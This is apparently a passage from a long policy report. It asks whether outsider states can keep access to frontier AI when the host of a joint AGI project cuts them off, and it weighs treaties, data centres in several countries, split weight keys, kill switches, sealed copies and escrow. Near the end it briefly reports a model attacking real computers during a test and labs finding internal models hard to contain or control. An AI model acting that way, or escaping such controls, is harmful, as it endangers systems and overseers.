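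OpenAI moved faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, which offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, with fewer safeguards than its public model. Still, OpenAI's example suggests that the EU agency could arrange access quickly under some conditions. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

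The June order also changed who decided which organisations got access. In April, Anthropic had mostly chosen its own partners for Mythos. By 26 June, the Commerce Secretary had a list of approved organisations that he could change at any time. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 began the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. According to Stanciuc, Washington later expanded allied access through Project Glasswing but still decided which allies could use the most capable models. Britain had been given access early, but the June order made no exception for the British institute that had tested Fable's safeguards, and in September the White House held up the institute's access to new models for 17 days.

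Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI, according to Sobhan. Stanciuc found that allies were both demanding access to American models and building their own defence AI before the NATO summit in July. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. For a ministry with vulnerable computers, access this summer was worth having even if it made the country more dependent later.

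The cutoff drew criticism in the United States too. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security, objected that the government had used a tool meant for foreign adversaries to disable a model it had already reviewed. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, questioned what the new use of export controls would mean for other American AI companies.

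### Customers without a treaty

For a joint project, the June order matters most because Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and couldn't. A project based in the United States might be in the same position. Even if its members voted to give Calder access and its managers signed a contract promising it, a Commerce Secretary could forbid them to provide it. The voting rules in Intelsat for AGI would not help if the American government acted under its own export law and the treaty did not prevent that.

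Nobody knows whether Washington would treat a treaty partner this way. Anthropic's foreign users were customers of a private company, and the US government had not promised them anything. Cutting off Calder in breach of a treaty would damage American credibility with every other member of the project, and some of those members might supply chips or chip-making machines that the project needed. The June order doesn't show how much weight a president would give to these costs in an emergency.

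Americans also lost access, which probably helped shorten the stoppage. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. American companies wanted the model back, and Legion went to court over it. These companies would have had less reason to complain if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners.

A joint project could probably do that. It would know which state each customer belonged to, especially if it checked identities to prevent distillation. Suppose it sold $2 trillion of services a year, including $2 billion to Calder. Stopping service to everyone for 19 days would cost the project about $104 billion in sales, while stopping service only to Calder would cost about $104 million, and voters in the core might not notice. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which also suggests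 that a project could cut off some customers while serving others.

The interruption did less damage than a similar one might do in a few years. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or tax offices could have come to depend on it. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8, which had recently been Anthropic's leading public model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might have particular trouble if their software automatically adopted the newest model. Calder's clinics would have lost nothing if they had stayed on Opus 4.8 until they had tested Fable 5, but if their software had switched on 9 June, it could have failed on 12 June.

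Even so, Calder would have had to act without knowing that Fable 5 would return on 1 July, because Lutnick's order had no end date. If adapting and retesting the clinic assistant for another model took six weeks, a ministry that started on 13 June would have spent the first 18 days on work it turned out not to need. Waiting would have been the right choice this time, but if the controls had lasted until December, the ministry's clinics would have lost weeks of service unnecessarily. Anthropic's customers had an evening to prepare, compared with almost a year for Russia's scientists at CERN.

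## Should an outsider accept access or build its own model?

In September 2026, three months after the cut-off, a group of European economists, politicians and computer scientists recommended that Europe keep relying on foreign models but get firmer guarantees from the suppliers. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) argues that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, from abroad or from its own developer, and concentrates on foreign access because a successful European project would cost so much. Its backers include Margrethe Vestager, a former EU competition commissioner, and Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics.

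Those who favor accepting access argue that training a frontier model costs more than most states can pay, that the users of a model gain most of its value, and that a supplier wants customers and will therefore keep selling. Those who want to build reply that a supplier can refuse service, raise its prices or hold back its best models, and that a state without skills of its own can't bargain for better terms. Europe is a good test of both arguments because it is rich enough to consider building and still depends on American models.

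### The price of catching up

Early estimates made a European project look affordable. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of CERN for AI at €30–35 billion over three years, and Petropoulos and colleagues repeated the figure in their 2025 blueprint. They pointed out that DeepSeek had recently done well with fairly modest resources and argued that new training methods gave latecomers a chance. They also thought European hospitals and manufacturers would use AI more if they had a local model they trusted.

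Later figures are far higher. The September strategy estimates that a serious attempt to catch up with the frontier would cost about €800 billion over the first three years, according to *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech commentary on the strategy. In November, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed €500 billion, partly from private investors and partly from the EU's next long-term budget (trend.at, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts and worked on the strategy, gave a still larger sum for data centres (medianet, *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor*, 2026).

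| What Europe would pay for | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A public institution for trustworthy AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Petropoulos and colleagues |
| More computing power and Europe's own top models | €500 billion | Von der Leyen, in trend.at |
| A serious attempt to reach the frontier | About €800 billion over three years | The September strategy, in Nič |
| Enough data centres to avoid depending on foreign powers | About €1.3 trillion by 2030 | Schnitzer, in medianet |

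These plans differ in scope, and CERN for AI was never meant to match the best models from its first day. But part of the difference in cost also comes from when the plans were written. The cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. If the cost of the whole institution had grown at that rate, the €30–35 billion plan of 2024 would have cost €370–430 billion by 2026.

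Spending €800 billion over three years would take about 1.4% of the EU's GDP each year. Europe could raise that much if governments and investors considered it urgent, but the same sum would fund Calder's entire government for more than 40 years. The first premise is therefore true of nearly every country, and for Europe the harder question is whether the spending would succeed.

Europe also lags in AI models, venture funding and computing capacity. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones, and that European start-ups attracted only 6% of the world's venture funding for AI. The September strategy sets a target of raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc,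 2026). If the world's capacity grew fivefold in that time, Europe's would have to grow fifteenfold.

The EU's existing programmes are tiny by comparison. In February 2026 the EU launched a competition for one European group to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (weights). The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing resources for a year, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. If all of EuroHPC's 30,324 GPUs were as fast as an H100, the winner's share would be at most 758 chips. Running all year, they could perform about 10^25 operations, or 2% of the number used in the largest training run Epoch AI lists.

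Nič reports that the strategy considers a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option, because Europe would spend a great deal and still need foreign models. This is a good argument against an underfunded attempt to overtake OpenAI, but it has less force against a programme with a smaller aim, such as keeping hospitals and tax offices running if access to foreign models were cut off for several months. A model for that purpose can be well behind the frontier and still be worth the money.

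### Who gains from a model, and who wants to sell it?

In the earlier example, a consultation in Calder's clinics cost 6.4 cents at Fable 5.2's prices. Suppose it saves ten minutes of a nurse's time, worth $2 at $12 an hour. Calder then keeps about $1.94, and would still keep $1.36 if the price rose tenfold. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, made a similar case for Europe in 2024, arguing that applications built below the frontier need far less computing power and investment and could raise productivity in many industries.

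But Calder keeps most of the $2 only while suppliers compete for its business. Forethought wants the joint project to have a monopoly for at least a short time, and a monopoly could charge $1.90 a consultation, which the health ministry might still pay. A user country also gains little if the model replaces its exports, or if its workers lose their jobs and the tax revenue moves abroad. The second premise is strongest for a model that helps people work and weakest for AGI.

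American companies currently want foreign customers. In October 2026, Google offered 200 European scientists access to its frontier models and to tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026). Companies have good reason to make such offers when they have spare chips.

A shortage of computing capacity could change that. The September strategy argues that developers can't build data centres fast enough, so they may not need European customers to make a profit. They would put domestic customers first if their government pushed them to or if doing so were more profitable, much as vaccine makers supplied rich countries first in 2021. A developer might also earn more by using a very capable model itself than by selling access to it. A state that accepts access is therefore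 betting on future demand for chips as well as on the supplier's goodwill.

### What building would protect against

The Centre for Future Generations favours building partly because foreign providers could restrict their service, as Anthropic had to do in June under an order from Washington. In July, the Commission complained in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier AI for cyber defence. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the Commission is preparing criteria for access, emergency measures in case a supplier or foreign government cuts off a model, and perhaps joint purchasing.

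The think tank goes too far in its response to the EU's AI plans, where it claims that Europe will never lose access if it develops the technology itself. A European model would still run on chips that American companies design, and the US government could stop sales of new ones. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament quoted by Euronews (2026), thinks Europe depends more on foreign infrastructure than on foreign models. But chips already in a European data centre would keep working after an export ban, so Europe would fall behind over months or years. That is much easier to cope with than losing a service in one evening.

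Building a model might also lower prices, even if few people used it. If Europe could answer a consultation for 20 cents with its own model, an American supplier would have trouble charging $1.90. This only works for tasks that both models can do, so a European model wouldn't affect the price of finding vulnerabilities that it couldn't find.

Technical skills help a state bargain, but other assets can too. Europe's best-known source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, and ASML doesn't need a European frontier model. In July the EU's AI Office published the views of more than 100 experts, who also listed market size, regulatory strength and industry as assets Europe could use. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), they wanted Europe both to remove the obstacles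 to building frontier models and to secure access to other countries' models. The report does not represent the Commission's official position.

This leverage is hard to use, though. Negele and colleagues note that geopolitical sensitivities limit it, and that partners may be reluctant to share more transformative AI whatever Europe offers. A ban on ASML's exports would hurt ASML, anger the Asian chipmakers that buy its machines and delay the chips Europe wants. The machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate.

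Skills help a state know what to ask for. Negele and colleagues observe that European policymakers often rely on outsiders for information about frontier AI because Europe has no leading developer. A government in that position might not notice that its contract covered only older models.

### Electricity in return for access

The September strategy proposes a trade it calls "compute for access". American and Chinese companies need places to build data centres quickly, and Europe has sites with good grid connections and, in some regions, cheap power. The host country would offer a site and a fast permit in return for guaranteed access on the same terms as customers in the company's own country, including access to restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing. A company that broke the contract would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips.

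A host country would otherwise earn little from such a data centre. According to *Tomorrow's market today*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a megawatt-hour of electricity in Europe cost about $95 in 2025, while renting out the newest chips for as long as that electricity would run them brought in around $8,540. A country that only supplied the power would get about 1% of the revenue. The owner would have to pay for the expensive chips out of the rest, but it would keep control of them.

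RAND recommends a similar approach, in which the EU becomes indispensable to AI developers instead of trying to make everything itself. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, asks whether companies and foreign governments would have enough reason to give Europe what it wanted in return. The June order gives grounds for doubt, because the US government stopped Anthropic from serving Europeans even though the company wanted to. If Europe had responded by taking over an American data centre, it would have gained chips but probably not the model, because the owner could have deleted the weights first.

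The European technology policy think tank interface warns that Europe has too few frontier developers to fill the gigafactory data centres it is planning. Foreign developers could fill them, which would suit the trade but make Europe more dependent on the same companies. There is some demand for a European supplier. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and three other investors have bought multi-year shares in computing capacity that the French developer Mistral has yet to build. South Africa's Aspen had no such buyers for its vaccine.

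European rules could reduce access too. In March, 25 heads of European cloud companies asked for strict ownership and control requirements in a planned EU law on cloud computing and AI. ICLE, a think tank that favours keeping foreign models available, argues that the rules on who may sell and buy access will determine what Europeans can do with AI. Requirements that protect a hospital from being cut off from abroad could also stop it from buying the best diagnostic model.

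### The models nobody can buy

Equal terms with American customers would protect Europe only if American customers could buy the best models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. It reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

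If a developer sold its second-best model to everyone and kept the best for its own research, Calder and an American hospital would have equal access. The developer, and any government it shared the best model with, would be ahead of both. This is a serious weakness in the case for accepting access, because an outsider can't tell how much it is missing.

The gap between public and internal models also weakens the case for building. A European model a year behind the public frontier would be even further behind the internal one. If the employees are right about the dangers, a new developer would face them with less experience. An outsider that objects to secret models may do better to demand inspections than to train a dangerous model of its own.

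In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back details of weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they have restricted access to these findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and said there was no immediate threat to the public. There are good reasons for the restriction, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it would help criminals. But without the details, a foreign central bank can't check whether its own systems are at risk, even if it has paid for API access.

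The same month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that such discoveries should be disclosed carefully but that the research shouldn't be slowed, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A state with its own strong model might find the same weaknesses, while a state without one could ask the project to promise to confidentially warn any government whose systems were in danger. The core would give up little by agreeing and wouldn't have to release a model.

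### Downloading a model instead

A published model lets a state avoid some of the risks of access without paying to train its own. As of December 2026, the best published models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

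If users could recognise the failures and discard them, Ergo would cost about an eighth as much as Opus 5.5 for each task completed. That might suit a tax office that checks every letter before posting it, but a hospital defending its network against an attacker with a better model would care much more about the tasks Ergo failed. The AI Office's experts call non-frontier models an imperfect substitute. Nič adds that customers spend a hundred times as much on American frontier models as on those of a European follower, although this may partly reflect better marketing and more computing capacity.

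Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, thinks Europe and other middle powers should worry less about this gap. He argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that they need the most useful models, not the most powerful ones, and should compete on how well they use AI. He also thinks no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order, including itself. His first argument holds for most clinics and offices. The second is a poor basis for defence policy, because Washington cut off its allies in June without any such collapse.

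Relying on Chinese releases is safer than relying on a Chinese API, but only for versions a state has already downloaded. China could tighten its export controls, and a company can stop publishing at any time. A state would also have to check the weights for hidden behaviour, which no test can fully rule out.

Europe has its own supplier, Mistral, which published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Public support is modest. The EU plans to spend €2 billion over seven years, or less than €300 million a year, on open-source alternatives in cloud computing, AI and cybersecurity combined, according to DigiconAsia.

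A successful joint project could eliminate this fallback. Intelsat for AGI proposes a training limit under which new open-weight models near the frontier would have to come from the project or from countries that stayed out. Calder can download a replacement for Fable today, but it should not count on being able to download one for AGI.

### What three kinds of outsider could demand

A rich bloc such as the EU should ask for more than a customer's rights. It could pay for a serious project of its own, and it has machines and a market that the core needs. In return for giving up its own frontier training, it could reasonably demand votes on major decisions, early testing by its own institutes and a copy of the weights on its territory. Until it gets them, buying access and paying for a fallback model makes sense, without claiming that the fallback will catch up with the frontier.

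European advisers think there is little time to make such a deal. The AI Office's experts believe the next one to two years could be decisive, and the EU's special envoy for industrial AI gave Europe 12 to 18 months in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). People who want governments to act often set short deadlines, so the exact numbers deserve some scepticism. But Europe's offer of sites and electricity will be worth less once developers have built their data centres elsewhere.

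Middle powers with talented engineers have disagreed about whether to build their own models. In 2024 Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, argued that India should leave large language models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on small models and useful applications. The Indian government supported model-building anyway, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to develop an Indian model with subsidised chips. Singapore has combined the two approaches. Its national AI programme trained its first SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages from scratch, then built later versions on published models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This taught its engineers a lot and let them change suppliers, but foreign companies still did the hardest part of the work.

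Such a country could ask for places on the training team, a fixed percentage of the project's chips, the right to fine-tune models and a leading role in safety research. It should negotiate before its engineers leave, because the core can hire a researcher from Bangalore or Singapore without giving that researcher's government anything.

A poor state with neither money nor scarce skills has little choice but to accept access. Calder can't credibly threaten to build a frontier model, so the core gains very little from its promise not to build one. Calder could still ask for low prices, the weights of older models, enough chips to run them, and the freedom to buy from a second supplier. None of these would cost the core much or create a rival.

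Poor states would have more influence if they negotiated together. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a plan for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to pay for computing, skills and local companies. Even the full amount would be well under a tenth of the September strategy's estimate of what Europe would need to reach the frontier. But the fund could pay for data centres shared by several countries, and a supplier that cut off one country might then lose all the others' business.

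## Which guarantees would make access hard to withdraw?

Countries that buy AI together can threaten to take all their business elsewhere, but a supplier may still be forced to cut one of them off. Suppose the United States hosts a joint AGI project and orders the project's operator to stop serving Calder, the fictional outer-tier country. The order has no end date and also forbids the operator to send Calder updates, chips or technical help. A guarantee is useful to Calder if it deters such an order or lets Calder's clinics and tax office keep working afterwards.

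### Promises in a treaty

A treaty could give Calder a right to service that members can suspend only by a supermajority. Intelsat for AGI includes a two-thirds vote on good standing, but this would protect Calder only if the vote were required to remove a country's standing. If the vote were required to confirm standing, the United States could end Calder's by voting no with its 52%. Forethought's draft also lists enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, so the United States could break the treaty and then block any penalty. Calder would want a rule barring governments from voting on their own breaches.

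A treaty binds governments, but an American operator would still have to obey American law, as Anthropic did in June. Congress could strengthen the treaty right by writing it into American law as an exemption from export controls, though a later Congress could repeal the exemption.

A 90-day notice period would give Calder enough time to adapt the clinic assistant to another model if that takes six weeks. But Calder could also use the time to copy the model. At 20,000 consultations a day, its clinics would collect 1.8 million answers in 90 days, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. A core would therefore want an exception for emergencies, but a government that wanted to cut Calder off quickly could call its reason an emergency.

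Arbitrators could rule that the order was unlawful, but they couldn't restore Calder's access to the operator's computers themselves. In July 2018 Iran asked the International Court of Justice to suspend American sanctions, relying on a 1955 treaty between the two countries. Eleven weeks later the court ordered the United States to allow exports of medicines, food and parts for aircraft safety to Iran. The US government announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

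Arbitration would work better if money for compensation were already set aside. If Calder spends $2 billion a year on the project's services, the core could deposit that amount with a neutral bank, which would pay Calder about $5.5 million for each day without service. The money would help pay for clerks and a replacement model, but a rich host might be willing to lose it to cut Calder off.

### Data centres and keys in several countries

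Forethought would put half of the project's computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. If Calder lost access to the American data centres, a Dutch one could serve it. But an American company running the Dutch data centre would still have to obey the US government. The June order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own staff. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder whom Anthropic had recently hired. To keep serving Calder, the Dutch site would have to be run by a Dutch company with its own staff and its own copy of the weights. The Dutch government would also have to resist American pressure, even though Calder might matter little to it.

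Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches that can shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the project after it creates AGI. A kill switch can't restore service to Calder, and a founder that used one in protest would also shut down the AI in its own hospitals. A government that controls a data centre might bypass the switch, unless the chips themselves can't run without a signal.

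The draft doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. If it could, and each of the nine had a 2% chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be:

1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%

If six founders had to agree, a wrongful shutdown would be far less likely, but so would a quick response to a real seizure.

The founders would also hold parts of the encrypted weights, if this proves technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. One way to do this is to encrypt the weights with a secret number, the key, and divide the key mathematically. With two holders, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, the key is 7. One holder gets the point (1, 10) and the other gets (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and find the 7, but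 either one alone could draw lines that cross the axis at any height. For six holders out of nine, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine:

*y* = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key.

This protects a model in storage much better than one in use. Once six founders have unlocked the model for ordinary service, the American data centres can keep running it and refuse only Calder. The project could require a fresh approval every week, which would let any four founders stop the model until Calder got its service back. Or six of the eight other founders could unlock a copy outside the United States. Both remedies depend on founders acting for Calder, because Calder would hold no part of the key.

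### A copy that outlasts the service

A licensed national body in Calder, like those in Belfield's plan, could run a sealed copy of the model, but Calder would depend on whoever renewed the copy's licence. If the operator renews a 30-day licence every day, Calder has about 30 days of service after the last renewal. The American order would stop the renewals, so Calder would want a neutral custodian to issue them. The copy could still fail if its hardware had to check with an American manufacturer before unlocking the weights. But the core worries that engineers with the machine in their own building might eventually break the seal.

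The project could also promise to release the weights to Calder if service stops. Software companies use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a third party keeps a program's source code and gives it to the customer if the supplier fails. A custodian in a neutral country could hold the weights and release them after, say, 14 days without service. To keep Calder from receiving an old model or a useless file, the project would have to deposit each new version, and the custodian would have to check that it runs.

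Releasing weights is a major decision in Forethought's draft, and the United States could block it once the dispute had begun. The members would therefore have to approve the release in advance. Calder would also need chips, which a non-member in good standing has no right to buy. The custodian would be another target for thieves, so the core might agree to deposit only models it considered safe to lose.

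### Making a refusal expensive

Joint purchasing gives small customers the bargaining power of a large one. In the earlier example, the project sold $2 trillion of services a year, and Calder bought 0.1% of them. If 30 similar countries bought together, their $60 billion would be 3% of sales, and their contract could require the operator to serve all of them or none. This would deter an operator that wanted to drop Calder for commercial reasons. If the American government ordered the operator to drop Calder, however, the operator would legally have to comply, and enforcing the contract would cut off the other 29 countries too. Those countries might prefer separate deals, as rich countries did when COVAX was trying to buy vaccines. A joint purchase from suppliers in two countries would protect Calder better, provided Calder's software already worked with both.

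Counter-leverage means threatening to withhold something the host needs. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled good that nuclear suppliers trade has six to 59 manufacturers. Forethought lists threats that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could make, such as withholding chip-making machines from the United States or selling them to China. It suggests that these countries form a coalition before negotiating, and says their threats might not need to be very credible because they would be asking the United States for fairly little.

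These threats may be more useful for getting good terms at the start than for reversing an order against Calder. A ban on new machines wouldn't stop existing factories or the chips already in American data centres. The Netherlands would lose sales immediately, while the United States might not run short of chips for many months. Calder has no chip-making industry, so it would need a treaty that obliged the Netherlands to act, and a Dutch government might still refuse.

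### What still runs after a day, a month and a year

The table assumes that Calder has only one guarantee at a time and that the American order stays in force for the whole year.

| Guarantee | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty right | Nothing, if the operator obeys the order | Nothing, while members argue | Nothing, even if members condemn the order |
| 90 days' notice and arbitration | Everything, if the host respects the notice | Everything, on the same condition | Whatever Calder moved elsewhere; perhaps compensation |
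| Dutch data centre with a Dutch operator | Everything, once Calder redirects its requests | Everything, if the Dutch government resists pressure | An older model, unless the Dutch site can update it |
| Kill switches | Nothing for Calder; nothing for anyone if a founder uses one | The same | The same |
| Split weights | Nothing | A copy outside the US, if six founders agree | The same copy, a year older |
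| Sealed copy in Calder | Essential services | Essential services, if a neutral body renews the licence | An older model on the remaining chips |
| Release after 14 days | Nothing | The model, if Calder has chips and staff ready | The same model, a year older |
| Joint purchase from two suppliers | The second supplier's model, for software already adapted | Most services, after more testing | The second supplier's newest model |
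| Chip-making equipment | Nothing | Nothing | Fewer new chips for the host, but no service for Calder |

If Calder's copy needs 12 H100 chips and each has a 10% chance of failing during the year, the chance that all 12 keep working is 0.9^12, or 28%. With three spare chips, the chance that at least 12 still work rises to 94%. At about $25,000 each, the spares would cost $75,000. These probabilities assume the chips fail independently, but a cooling failure could damage all 15 at once. A more capable model might need 1,000 chips, and Calder should expect about 100 of them to fail in a year.

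A year-old model may still diagnose fevers well, especially if the ministry adds new treatment guidelines to each request. It would be much less useful for defending hospital computers against attackers with newer models.

A fallback that nobody has used may fail when Calder first needs it. Calder could send 1,000 of its 20,000 ordinary daily consultations (5%) to the sealed copy and have doctors check a sample of the results. This would keep its staff in practice and show how many services the copy could support.

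Larger partners would have more trouble replacing lost capacity. *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 16 times the EU's AI supercomputing capacity. If Europe lost access to US capacity, it would probably have to choose which services to keep, even if it had every model's weights.

### The EU's contingency plan

On 7 July 2026, a week after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The plan covers access to AI for cyber defence, not for work in clinics or tax offices. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are to write a "Blueprint" for how developers can give European organisations access to their most capable models. It should set criteria for different kinds of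 applicant, such as national authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and security conditions to prevent misuse. The Commission also wants developers to give European organisations early notice of planned access programmes.

The Blueprint should also specify what the EU will do if a developer or foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The plan doesn't describe these measures. The Commission will separately explore whether EU money, including through joint procurement, could help governments get access to models they need quickly for general use.

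None of this would oblige a developer to keep serving Europe. The plan explicitly creates no new duties for developers, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that it has no legal force. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to use its power under the AI Act to remove a model from the European market, but that doesn't help when the developer has already stopped selling there.

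ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, which an EU spokesman credited to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). So this was probably a voluntary arrangement that Anthropic could end. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated on 24 November, still describes the Blueprint as future work, although that wording may date from July.

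Europe has also taken a small step towards a fallback. On 2 December, seven EU countries and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The September strategy estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier could cost about 800 times the initial funding, so the laboratory won't replace American models soon.

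### When the core has a good reason to stop

Suppose the American government was right, and the project's model had begun attacking real computers, as Mythos 5 did during a British test in July. If every customer used an API, the operator could switch the model off within minutes. If 30 countries had sealed copies with 30-day licences, some copies could run for up to another month, so the licence that protects Calder from a political cut-off would also expose everyone else to a dangerous model. The custodian could send a signal to stop Calder's copy sooner, but Calder could block it by disconnecting the computer.

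Automatic release of the weights is even harder to reconcile with safety. If a ministry in Calder used the model to design a weapon and the operator cut off its access, the release would give the ministry an unmonitored copy. The ministry could then train away the model's refusals, and nobody could take the copy back. The treaty could make an exception for misuse, but then the host could accuse Calder of misuse whenever it wanted to avoid releasing the weights.

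Kill switches make access easier to withdraw. They let several governments stop an unsafe model, including one that the United States wants to keep running, but they also increase the number of governments that could cut off Calder's access.

A reasonable compromise is to guarantee older models more firmly than new ones. The project could give Calder a sealed copy of a model that had been on general sale for a year, and keep the power to switch off newer ones. Researchers would have had time to find the older model's faults. Today's best published models are also months behind the frontier, so a year-old model might add little to what criminals can already download. This second argument would weaken if the project's success left nobody else publishing comparable models.

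### Telling a safety stop from a political one

Two days after the June order, the Commission cautioned that measures against the risks of advanced AI shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). This suggests a test. If a model is too dangerous for a hospital in Calder, the host should have to explain why an American hospital may use it. The June order as written would have failed this test, because it restricted only foreigners. A government responding to misuse does have to single someone out, but it should name the accounts and the conduct without restricting Calder's other users.

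Several other rules would make a false safety claim harder to sustain. Belfield suggests that before starting a training run, developers submit a structured argument that it is acceptably safe. A government that stops a model could also have to submit a written argument within three days, identifying the danger and the evidence for it. The order could expire after 14 days unless an independent body renewed it, and the rules could require the operator to keep an older model available in the meantime. Under these rules, an outside body would have reviewed the June controls before they ended on their eighteenth day, and a host that wanted to punish Calder would have had to leave Calder's clinics running.

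The host government would be a poor judge of its own order, and a vote of the project's members would give the United States a majority or something close to a veto. An ordinary court might be independent but lack the technical knowledge to decide quickly. A standing panel of specialists from several national safety institutes would be better, if it had enough access to check the claim. EU rules published on EUR-Lex show what that access could include. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may ask for access to the model through an API, or to the source code, the weights or the computers that host the model. It may also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.

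Finding enough experts would be difficult. The EU's AI Office began enforcing its rules with 36 people, according to The Next Web. A panel might also have to examine a complicated cyber attack within days, and the host might refuse to share secret intelligence. The panel could include members with security clearance, or presume that an order is political if the host won't show anyone the evidence. That presumption would sometimes be wrong, since a government may have to protect a source inside a hostile state.

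An international judge has some political support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. That body could judge disputed decisions to stop access as well as new models, but the United States could ignore its rulings unless the body had some control over the service. For example, the body could hold the key that renews Calder's sealed copy. The host could then stop the API immediately, but only the body could let the copy's licence expire.
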